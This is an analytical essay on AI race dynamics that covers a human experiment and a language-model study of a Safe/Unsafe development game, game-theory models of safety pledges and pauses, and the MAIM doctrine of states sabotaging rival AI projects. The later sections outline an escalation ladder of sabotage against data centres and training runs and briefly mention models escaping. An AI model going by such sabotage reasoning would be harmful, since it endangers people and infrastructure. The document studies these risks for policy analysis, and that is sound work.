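Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338. From the second round on, participants played Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time at both 60 and 90 percent.

The researchers preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected more Safe play at 90 percent than at 60, and they expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by their choice of gamble in a separate task, to affect how often they played Unsafe. Participants in the 10 percent group, which was added later, played Unsafe more often than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for each race's history.

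The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the best predictor of Unsafe play was the rival's previous move. Among participants who had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. This fits with people responding to a rival's recklessness by becoming reckless themselves, but part of the effect may come from some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In the preregistered type of analysis, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

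The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a participant was behind raised the odds of Unsafe play by about a third (p = 0.048, or 0.113 without adjusting for the participant's first move). After a round in which both had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with leaders slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. The experiment doesn't establish that falling behind drives unsafe development, though that is a reasonable hypothesis for the next experiment.

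The stakes were a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the winner, whereas an AI accident could hurt everyone. Every participant also had a rival, so we can't tell from the data how much Unsafe play the competition caused. Most importantly for safety commitments, participants could not make promises, so the experiment is evidence about how people respond to a rival's conduct but little evidence about whether they would keep a promise.

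### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, published in August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 22 and 33 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for humans.

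GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54 percent. However, the rival's last move was the best predictor of what people would do, while it helped little in predicting what GPT-5.4-nano would do. This difference matters more for triggers than the average does, because a promise to be careful if the other side is careful can influence only a player who responds to rivals.

Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe in almost every round when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. It played Unsafe in 33 percent of rounds overall, which suggests that it also played mostly Safe when the maximum risk was 60 percent. These choices give two players the highest combined payoff. But the model was playing a copy of itself, which tends to make the same choice, so the result does not show how it would play against a reckless rival.

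Instructions had a much larger effect on models than personal attitudes had on people. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very risk-tolerant, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human participants, measured attitudes to risk were almost unrelated to Unsafe play.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16 percent of the time in races with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, so unsafe play did not rise steadily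 with the number of rivals. But the payoffs also changed with the number of players, which makes these figures hard to compare.

### Copying a rival's last move

The game in these experiments belongs to a line of theory that began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that paper's model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can move faster by skimping on safety. The danger grows with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially if taking risks contributes more to winning than skill does.

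*Racing to the Precipice* also reports the surprising result that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another. For example, a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that a small cut in safety could put it in front. This complicates the case for openness between rivals. A matching promise requires evidence that a competitor is careful, but evidence of how close that competitor is to its next breakthrough could speed up the race. An outside evaluator can help by confirming that a company's safeguards are in place without revealing its progress.

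*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whichever strategy is earning the most. Some players always play Safe, some always play Unsafe, and a third kind plays Safe in the first round and then copies the rival's last move. This third strategy, known as tit for tat, is about the simplest possible commitment that depends on what a competitor does.

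Whether copying sustains safety depends on the length of the race. In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than anything the players earn on the way. Let v be the speed of an Unsafe player, when a Safe player's speed is 1, and let p be the chance that a player who is always Unsafe loses everything. Two Unsafe players share the prize just as two Safe players do, but they finish v times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − p. Both would therefore do better by playing Safe if

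p > 1 − 1/v.

That is not enough for safety to spread. Suppose a player is equally likely to meet a Safe or an Unsafe rival. A Safe player gets half a prize from the Safe rival and nothing from the Unsafe one. An Unsafe player gets a whole prize from the Safe rival and half from the Unsafe one, with both amounts multiplied by v(1 − p). The Safe player comes out ahead only if ½ > 1.5 × v(1 − p), which means

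p > 1 − 1/(3v).

With v = 1.5, as in the experiment, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between these thresholds, players would be better off if everyone played Safe, but Unsafe play takes over. With five teams instead of two, the upper threshold rises to 94 percent because a single Unsafe team is enough to win the race.

Copying does not change these thresholds, because by the time the copier reacts, the Unsafe rival has a lead that the copier never makes up.

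In a long race, the earnings from each round matter more than a distant prize, and copying works much better. The copier loses one round to an Unsafe rival and then matches the rival's play. With the same round payoffs as in the experiment, copying does better than constant Unsafe play once the risk p exceeds 25 percent, while unconditional safety does so only above 64 percent.

Outside enforcement can reverse that ranking, making unconditional safety a better strategy than copying a rival's moves. If a regulator has a 50 percent chance of catching each Unsafe move, and a player who is caught earns nothing that round, the formulas of Han and colleagues imply that unconditional safety does better than Unsafe play at any level of risk. Copying does better than Unsafe play only when the risk is above about 17 percent, because the regulator also catches the copier when it retaliates. So a promise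 to match rivals is most useful where nobody else punishes unsafe rivals, and a company with a competent regulator may do better by promising unconditional safety.

These results suggest that a promise to match rivals suits developers that expect to compete for customers over many years. It suits them much less well if the first company to automate AI research will win everything, which is the situation Anthropic's matching promise covers. In races with more than two teams, the copying strategy plays Safe only if every other team did so in the previous round, so one unsafe team is enough to make it stop. Anthropic's promise has the same weakness.

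In the original model, every company also competes equally with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) found much less Unsafe play when a few players competed with many others and most competed with only a few. A regulator might then influence the whole field by focusing on the few companies with the most competitors.

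People do not behave much like the players in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han built a version for their own experiment, adding a strategy that starts Unsafe and then copies. According to Pham and colleagues' reconstruction, this version predicts, at its main settings, 98 percent Unsafe play when the maximum risk is 60 percent and 2 percent when it is 90 percent. Volunteers played Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both cases. The version that fits the data best assumes a lot of random behaviour, so the thresholds are better read as a guide to incentives than as forecasts.

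### Voluntary promises with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models a short race before which each player can offer to play Safe. The commitment takes effect only if both players agree. A player who refuses can play Unsafe without penalty, but one who agrees and then plays Unsafe is slowed down, either by an outside institution or by the rival, who also loses some speed by punishing.

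In the model's most important conditional strategy, players sign, play Safe if the other side signs, play Unsafe if it doesn't, and punish anyone who signs and cheats. Over a certain range of risk, players tend to race even though they would be better off if everyone played Safe, and this strategy spreads in the lower part of that range. At higher risks, most players play Safe without signing, while at low risks most refuse to sign and openly play Unsafe.

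The penalties are essential. In the main examples, a penalty cuts an Unsafe player's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing a cheater slows the punisher as much as the cheater, some players sign a commitment and then break it. Punishment by an institution works about as well as punishment by rivals. Halving the penalty makes safe behavior less common where it is most needed.

None of the arrangements companies have adopted so far has all of these parts. Anthropic's matching promise depends on rivals' conduct, but the rivals have not signed it and nobody punishes a breach. Companies have signed the White House Accord, but it has no penalties. California can fine a company for breaking its own safety framework, but a $1 million fine is tiny compared with the model's penalty, which takes away two thirds of a developer's speed. A regulator could come closer to the model by making violators pause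 training.

Han and colleagues see another advantage in voluntary promises. Punishing all Unsafe play also discourages risks that they consider worth taking, whereas players who never sign a promise remain free to take them. But in the model, whether a risk is worth taking depends only on the players' own gains and losses. With v = 1.5, a development method with a 30 percent chance of disaster would count as beneficial innovation. That may be acceptable when the disaster is a failed product, but not when it could kill people outside the race, and letting companies opt out is then much harder to defend.

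### When pausing serves a state's own interest

Critics of a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything of economic value, often say that no state would find it rational to stop. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a state might. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban. Their model has two states, a leader and a laggard, and four main variables:

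- **Capability gap (Δ):** how far the leader is ahead, with 0 meaning that the two are level.
- **Winner's advantage (W):** how much better it is to win than to lose. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W.
- **Cost of losing control (C):** the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against the value of a safe win. Both states suffer it, whoever caused it.
- **Uncertainty (σ):** how easily the laggard can win in spite of the gap.

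Each state chooses once, either to pause or to race. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, so if it wins, it wins safely. A state that races has a safety level s of 0.85, so if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance that everyone loses control. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

If only one of them races, it gains a speed advantage, g = (1 − s)/σ. A state prefers to pause when C is at least as high as the relevant threshold:

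| | Threshold for C |
|---|---|
| Leader, if the laggard pauses | W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−g)) × (1 − P) − 1 |
| Laggard, if the leader pauses | W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−g)) × P − 1 |
| Leader, if the laggard races | sW/(1 − s) × (e^g − 1) × (1 − P) − 1 |
| Laggard, if the leader races | sW/(1 − s) × (e^g − 1) × P − 1 |

In a race where the winner gets everything (W = 1), with σ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.1, P is 0.73 and g is 1.5. The four thresholds, in the order of the table, are 0.39, 2.79, 4.31 and 13.4.

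A joint pause can last only if the laggard's loss from a catastrophe, C, is at least 2.79 times the value of a safe win. If both states pause, the laggard has a 27 percent chance of winning, so pausing is worth 0.27, counting a safe win as 1. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance rises to 62 percent, but each win carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.62 × (0.85 − 0.15C). The two are equal when C is 2.79. Below that, the laggard would break a joint pause, and both states race.

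Above 4.31, the leader pauses even if the laggard races, and the laggard then prefers to pause too. Between 2.79 and 4.31, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, because each state wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. A conditional promise can decide the outcome only in this range, because the laggard would not keep its promise at lower values and both states would pause without one at higher values.

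The size of the lead changes the picture considerably:

| Leader's lead (Δ) | Both race | Trust needed | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.87 | Never | Above 8.87 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | Never | Above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.35 | Never | 1.35 to 3.56 | Above 3.56 |

Promises matter most between states that are nearly level. A state with a large lead is willing to pause at a fairly low C, but the laggard then sees a chance to catch up. In that range, the leader could not credibly promise to pause only if the laggard does, because the leader prefers to pause anyway.

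Making defeat less damaging also helps sustain a pause. If W falls from 1 to 0.7 in the worked example, a joint pause can last once C reaches 1.65 instead of 2.79, and it becomes the only stable outcome at 2.71 instead of 4.31. A credible offer by the leading state to share the benefits of AI might therefore support a pause as much as better monitoring would.

The word "pause" is misleading here because one of the two states always builds superintelligence in the formulas. If both pause, one still wins the race, but more slowly and with no risk. Neither state would win under a lasting ban, so a laggard that fears defeat might prefer a ban to this kind of pause, while a confident leader might prefer the pause.

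The results are also sensitive to the assumed 15 percent risk, which Roussel and colleagues based on expert surveys. With a 5 percent risk, the laggard in the worked example would not join a pause until C reached 4.75, while the leader would pause alone once C reached 2.31.

Nobody has measured C, which is how bad losing control would be relative to how good winning would be. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and government summits as signs that people increasingly fear a loss of control. These show concern, but not that any government would put C as high as three or four. The model also gives both states the same C. In the worked example, a leader that puts C at 10 would pause whatever happened, while a laggard that puts it at 1 would keep racing.

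### Verification, partial pauses and attacks

The results about copying and penalties bear directly on promises that depend on competitors, because both concern how a player responds to a rival's conduct. The rates of Unsafe play in the experiments are less relevant, because players could not announce a trigger or hide a violation from their rivals, who saw every move. The 2019 model allows for violations that the public does not detect, but its copying players still know exactly what their rivals did. These games therefore cannot show how many false alarms a trigger can tolerate, which strongly affected the outcome in the earlier two-developer example.

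*Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026) includes the cost of monitoring. In its main scenario, a follower starts six months behind the leader, and AI would take 18 months to reach its full potential at top speed. The two sides plan a joint pause of 36 months and do equal amounts of safety research. The agreement is sustainable only until about month 25, or about month 32 if AI would take 36 months at top speed. On these assumptions, the parties to a long pause should plan to renegotiate before its end date, even if nobody has cheated.

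In the same model, a leader can pause alone for at most about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. This is much longer than the three-month trial pause considered earlier, but it largely reflects an assumption that the follower needs about a year to catch up.

Most of the games also force a player to choose between full restraint and full speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), two companies can choose any speed in between. Safety research advances at a constant rate, which is slower than AI's top speed. In one pattern of play, the company in front races until its AI is a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The company behind always races. Once the companies are level, both pause if they are not too far ahead of safety research, and otherwise both race.

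Suppose safety research advances at half of top speed, and the leader pauses when it is six months of full-speed work ahead of safety research. Safety research would need 12 months to catch up, but a rival three months behind would catch up with the leader after three. The two companies would then have to pause together or resume the race. This closely resembles Anthropic's promises to delay while it is clearly ahead and to match careful competitors in a close race.

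Even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI can, there is still an equilibrium in which both companies race, because neither gains by pausing when it expects the other to continue. Published triggers for pausing could help if each company believes the other's, because each would then know what the other intends to do.

Players in these games cannot attack or sabotage each other. A laggard can only keep racing or accept that it may lose, so the models cannot show when a trigger would provoke a first strike. This omission matters most in Roussel and colleagues' game when the leader pauses while the laggard races. If the leader could disable the laggard's project, it would risk less by pausing, but a laggard that expected such an attack would have a reason to hide its work or strike first.

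## Threats to sabotage a rival state's AI project

Unlike the players in these games, states can attack a rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that they would do so. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

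*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, and that a state that lost control of it could destroy them. Rivals would therefore disable the project before either could happen. Because every great power's AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, each would expect a bid for dominance to fail and would have less reason to attempt one. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

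The analogy with nuclear deterrence is loose, because nuclear retaliation follows an attack, while under MAIM the attack comes before the feared weapon exists. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call it preemption, but much of it would be preventive action, since the target might be months or years away from being able to harm anyone.

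### The ladder and what starts the climb

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as a ladder, which gives the target several chances to back down:

1. Spies find out how far the project has got.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly degrade training runs or damage equipment.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres, for instance through their cooling systems or power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the facilities.
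5. The conflict widens to threats or attacks against targets unrelated to AI.

The trigger is much less definite than the response. Hendrycks and colleagues direct the threat at "destabilizing" AI projects but don't define the term precisely. Their clearest example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research needed to build the next generation of AI. But a rival might also attack simply because it believed a project posed an unacceptable risk.

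Each state therefore judges for itself whether anyone has met the trigger, decides whether and how to respond, and can change its mind at any time. MAIM is closer to a prediction about how frightened governments behave than to the automatic commitment that the word "assured" suggests. Its proponents also want it to become policy. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they say the United States must make clear its position on rivals' destabilizing projects.

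Hendrycks and Khoja narrow the example a little by limiting "recursion" to fully autonomous research, not research in which AI assists people. A foreign intelligence service would still find the narrower version hard to apply. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether AI had doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, although both had access to internal data.

### Delaney's version of the argument

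In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney restates MAIM as three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the attacker, though the logic applies to any two rivals.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If China expects this, it will attack American AI projects to prevent it.
3. If China attacks, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

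He separates two conclusions that people often treat as one. The first is a prediction that attacks, or the threat of them, will keep the United States from building superintelligence alone. The second is a recommendation that both countries advance slowly together while each can still sabotage the other, because this is the safest likely path. Someone who thinks the attacks might lead to nuclear war could accept the prediction and reject the recommendation.

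Delaney gives the premises probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming the ones before it, which multiply to about 25 percent. He describes this as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But he counts the second premise as true only if China's attacks cause a delay of that length, so by his numbers the chance of the delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. The 25 percent is the chance that the attacks cause the delay and the United States then backs down. That leaves about 17 percent for the worst case, in which China's attacks do serious damage and the United States doesn't back down. His definition also leaves out a threat so effective that China never has to carry it out, which is the aim of deterrence.

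### Would China expect to lose its power?

A small lead could grow quickly once AI does most AI research, and China would probably have spies close enough to notice. An American AI that escaped control would threaten China too. For Delaney, the main uncertainty is how seriously Chinese officials would take such speculative dangers. He also thinks influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence, so they may notice late.

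The political scientist James Fearon doubts that a lead in AI would let a state overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he notes that North Korea is safe from invasion although the United States has a vastly larger economy and thousands more warheads. To change this, AI would have to enable a state to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in one attack or stop nearly all of them in flight. A disarming attack would require thousands of uncertain steps to work the first time, without realistic rehearsal, while the defender hides submarines and builds decoys. A state facing a perfect missile shield could deliver its bombs some other way. Fearon sees Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, as partly a response to American missile defences.

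Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the speed at which a state with superintelligence could invent and build new weapons matters more than any single weapon. They name better missile defences and destructive cyberweapons as possibilities, but do not explain how these would overcome the obstacles Fearon describes. Fearon's technical argument seems stronger.

Whether or not Fearon is right, MAIM depends on what China believes. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power. China may see a company as a government project even if the company thinks it is only racing its competitors.

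Fear of a sudden, severe disadvantage does not seem widespread so far. Michael Mazarr, an analyst at RAND, wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* in early 2026 that, according to most reports, Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual and did not expect such a disadvantage. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give one country complete control.

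### Would it attack, and would the United States back down?

If China expected to lose its power, it would have little reason to trust an American promise of restraint, since the promise would matter most when nobody could enforce it, though the United States might still find ways to limit its own power to attack. China could also agree to slow its own AI work in return for an American slowdown, which would make it easier for the United States to accept a settlement. If China attacked while racing ahead with its own AI work, it would probably provoke a war.

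Chinese strikes on American soil would invite retaliation, and China has less dangerous options. It could steal the leading model's weights and stay close behind, although it might lack the computing power to make full use of them. Fearon's argument suggests that a state that fears for its nuclear deterrent could also build more missiles or hide its submarines better, which is much safer than bombing a nuclear power's data centres.

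Governments also don't regard AI research as a reason for war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but states already tolerate a good deal of spying and hacking, so they are far more likely to spy on or hack a rival's AI project than to attack it physically.

American leaders would want to avoid nuclear war, and they could cite their own safety concerns to back down without admitting it. But they might think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" and done little afterwards. They might also see any concession as weakness, or keep working at protected sites.

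In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the assumptions of Americans who want to race to superintelligence to argue against racing. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then racing to build it also raises the risk of war between great powers. A policymaker who cites that advantage as a reason to race therefore can't consistently dismiss how rivals would react to it.

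### Estimates of the risk of preventive war

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) analysed three scenarios for how the pressure to attack might lead to war and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. Patell and Guest place this estimate at the low end of expert opinion and the view of Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. Hendrycks and Khoja write that escalation is "unavoidable" if states are rational and do not cooperate.

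Delaney is also more worried than Burdette and Demelash. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's 1995 theory that rational states should prefer a settlement to war, because war destroys things both sides value. They may still fight because each hides its real strength and resolve, or because one of them can't credibly promise to keep the settlement later. Delaney thinks superintelligence creates both problems, especially the second, and that the risk of war before one state builds it is significant. This conclusion, though based on Fearon's theory, is more alarmed than Fearon's own assessment of AI.

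Part of the disagreement is about which events to count. Delaney's 42 percent figure includes cyberattacks short of war, so someone could accept it and still think war unlikely.

Burdette and Demelash also found that a state would be relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. If they are right, the leader is the more likely attacker, whereas discussions of MAIM usually describe a state that is behind attacking the leader. The leader may be more likely to attack because it already knows what the technology can do, while a state that is behind has to act on a forecast.

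### What the threat would need in order to deter

A threat of sabotage can deter a state only if that state knows which actions would trigger an attack and the state making the threat can detect them in time. The attack must also do enough damage, and the attacker must be able to withstand retaliation. States that avoid the triggering actions must believe that they will be safe. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies similar conditions and finds that MAIM fails several of them. MIRI is a nonprofit that favours stopping the development of superintelligence altogether, so it shares MAIM's aim but doubts that threats of sabotage are a good way to achieve it.

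It is hard to draw a visible line that would trigger sabotage, because a state can approach fully automated research in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. The state may not intend to automate AI research at all. A model trained to write better software will usually also be better at AI research, so there may be no separate "destabilizing" project to forbid.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need a precise threshold. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney adds that Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but that the uncertainty still restrains Russia.

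In these examples, however, the forbidden act is easy to see. Everybody would know if the power grid failed or a jet crossed a border, though they might be unsure how much harm is too much. With AI, a government may not know what its rival has done. Russia can also stay well away from the limit without giving up anything important, whereas an AI developer moves towards it by improving its products.

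**Timely detection.** MIRI worries that automated research could produce a decisive advantage too quickly for anyone to detect it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that a rival's progress is harder to observe than MAIM's proponents admit. MIRI also argues that the proposal is circular, because the threat of sabotage is meant to win access for inspectors, but a state may not know when to carry out the threat without them.

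Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that governments would spy on and fear one another anyway, but a public doctrine of sabotage might still make it easier to justify an attack on weak evidence. In the Perry World House volume, the political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the uncertain period before advanced AI arrives is the most dangerous, so faster development with visible test results and computing use could be safer. But if MAIM's proponents are right, visible progress towards superintelligence would provoke an attack.

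Analysts disagree about whether sabotage could do enough damage for the threat to work. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that states can sabotage frontier AI because it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, data centres that give off too much heat to bury easily, and chips from a few fragile supply chains. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argue that neither rival could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. MIRI adds that a developer can restart a sabotaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, sabotage by both sides slowed AI development but never stopped it.

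An attacker that only wants to keep its rival's lead small could delay the project instead of destroying it, though it may have to attack repeatedly. Amodei estimates that the American lead is six to 12 months at most, so a six-month delay would remove at least half of it.

The prospect of delay does less to deter the target from pursuing its project. Critics at RAND argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project an enemy destroys, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that tries would also have to pay for protection and risk further escalation. The threat would be stronger if a state that complied could keep most of the benefits of ordinary AI, because it would then have something to lose.

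**Bearable retaliation.** An attacker can limit retaliation by hiding its identity. In the same volume, Karl Mueller of RAND notes that this weakens any threat to punish attacks on AI projects, according to the editors' summary. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works whether or not the victim can identify the attacker, since the prospect of sabotage deters either way. But they also want attackers to use early sabotage to warn the target that it has crossed a line. A developer that blames a failed training run on a software bug will miss the warning. To get it across, the attacker has to admit responsibility, at least privately, and accept the risk of retaliation.

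**Assurance.** Schelling's threat "One more step and I shoot" implies a promise not to shoot if the other person stops. MAIM includes no such promise. If a rival may attack whenever it feels threatened, a state cannot protect its project by showing restraint. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the Perry World House volume, therefore distinguishes a preemptive strike from the enforcement of a defined safety standard. He would specify a trigger for each response, beginning with measures such as tariffs or cutting off chips and leaving military action for extreme cases. This would provide much better assurance than MAIM, but states would first have to agree on the standards and how to check them.

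### How often a cautious state would attack by mistake

Suppose a state becomes suspicious of foreign AI projects on 1,000 occasions, and the project has crossed the red line in 5 percent of them. The state's detector flags 90 percent of the projects that have crossed the line, but also 10 percent of those that have not.

| | Over the line | Below the line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
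| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged projects, or 32 percent, are over the line. Suppose an attack always works, and the state would lose 20 by attacking a project and 100 by ignoring one that is over the line. Its expected loss from ignoring a flagged project is 0.32 × 100, or 32, which is more than 20. It therefore attacks every flagged project, although about two in three are not over the line.

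This is rational for the attacker but can still be bad for the states as a group. The attacker loses 2,800 by carrying out the 140 attacks and saves 4,500. If each mistaken attack makes its victim lose 30, the victims lose 2,850 in total, and the combined losses of 5,650 exceed the savings. Because these victims kept to the rule, they would have the strongest grievance and perhaps the strongest wish to retaliate.

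A slightly better detector can lead to more mistaken attacks. With a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, only 19 percent of flagged projects would be over the line. The state would expect to lose 19 by ignoring a flagged project and 20 by attacking it, so it would never attack. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 10 percent makes the evidence just good enough to act on, and the number of mistaken attacks rises from zero to 95. Cutting it further, to 1 percent, would reduce that number to about ten.

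Checking each flagged project a second time also helps. If the second check is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors, the state attacks about 50 projects, and about four in five of those attacks are justified. It misses about ten real projects instead of five. The second check adds little if both rely on the same informant. It also takes time, and a state that expects automated research to move quickly may not think it has enough.

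The decision also depends on how well sabotage works. If an attack prevented the loss only 60 percent of the time, a state that attacked a flagged project would avoid an average loss of 19 but lose 20 by attacking, so it would hold back. If MIRI's doubts about sabotage are right, deterrence is weaker, but mistaken attacks are also somewhat less likely. The state would also hold back if it expected retaliation to raise its loss from attacking above 32, so an innocent developer's government may have good reason to threaten retaliation.

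### How a rival might respond to a public line

If a government announces a fixed line, some rivals might stop short of it but still prepare to cross it quickly. For example, if the line is fully autonomous AI research, a developer could let AI design and run every experiment while a person approves each one. The developer would remain below the line even if that person never refused, and could cross it in a day by removing the approval step.

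If a state makes its red line public, its rival also learns what to hide. The rival could split a training run among several sites, keep its best model for internal use, or describe automated research as ordinary software development. Delaney notes that if the United States expected China to attack and expected to back down itself, its best strategy might be to avoid racing visibly.

The rival might instead protect its sites. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to be slow and expensive, and would treat it as confirmation of hostile intentions if the rival had also refused negotiations and inspections. Mazarr recommends some of the same measures because he thinks dispersed and well-defended AI infrastructure would calm both sides, much as nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike did in the Cold War. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk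 and Promoting Stability*, also prefer resilience to threats. A peaceful state has good reasons to protect its data centres too, so protection alone is weak evidence of a state's intentions. It also gives a frightened opponent a reason to attack before the work is finished.

Company safety promises make it harder for MAIM to work. Delaney points out that anyone who wants it to work should want data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and should not want the strongest cybersecurity. Anthropic, however, recommends that the developers of the most advanced models protect them against theft by states, and OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. These measures reduce the danger of models being stolen or escaping, but they also make a project harder for a foreign government to watch or quietly disrupt, which leaves that government with options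 that are more violent.

The most dangerous response to such a threat is to strike first. A state about to cross the threshold for sabotage might disable the forces it expects to attack it. It might also speed up its AI project, because Mazarr and his colleagues argued that whoever reaches superintelligence before the attack may be able to block it. A state that is behind would then want to attack earlier, while it still could. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose open war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. Roussel and colleagues found that fear of a rival's first-mover advantage can keep nearly level states racing, and the option to attack gives those states another way to act on that fear.

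Mazarr and his colleagues warned that all this could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". MIRI would reduce the danger by setting the threshold for a response much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Other states can observe these more easily, and would have months or years to respond to a violation. However, states would give up many of the benefits of advanced AI along with its dangers, and would now have to limit factories and data centres that already exist.

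## How a leading state could limit its own power to attack

A rival has less reason to sabotage an AI project if it expects to be safe after the project succeeds. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could create that expectation. They define "restraint" as deciding not to threaten another country's survival, even with AI that would make this easy, and call the act that rivals fear "trampling". Companies build the models, but the government has to make the promise of restraint because it could buy dangerous capabilities from those companies and it controls the armed forces that would use them.

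The United States could limit its own power to attack without slowing down or sharing its technology. This differs from restraint in foreign policy, which usually means fewer military commitments abroad. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* (January 2026) recommends restraint in foreign policy, along with lighter regulation of AI companies at home and less alarm about China's progress. These policies might ease tension for a while, but a future government would still be free to use whatever the companies had built.

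### Why a promise may not survive a shift in power

*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon 1995) argues that rational states fight preventive wars because a rising state cannot bind itself to behave well once it is strong, not because its growing strength is itself a reason to attack. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes how bargaining fails in this situation. A temporarily strong state can use its strength to lock in a good outcome, so to prevent this, the weaker side must promise it at least as much in future. If power shifts far and fast enough, the weaker side will want to break that promise later. The stronger side foresees this and attacks while it can.

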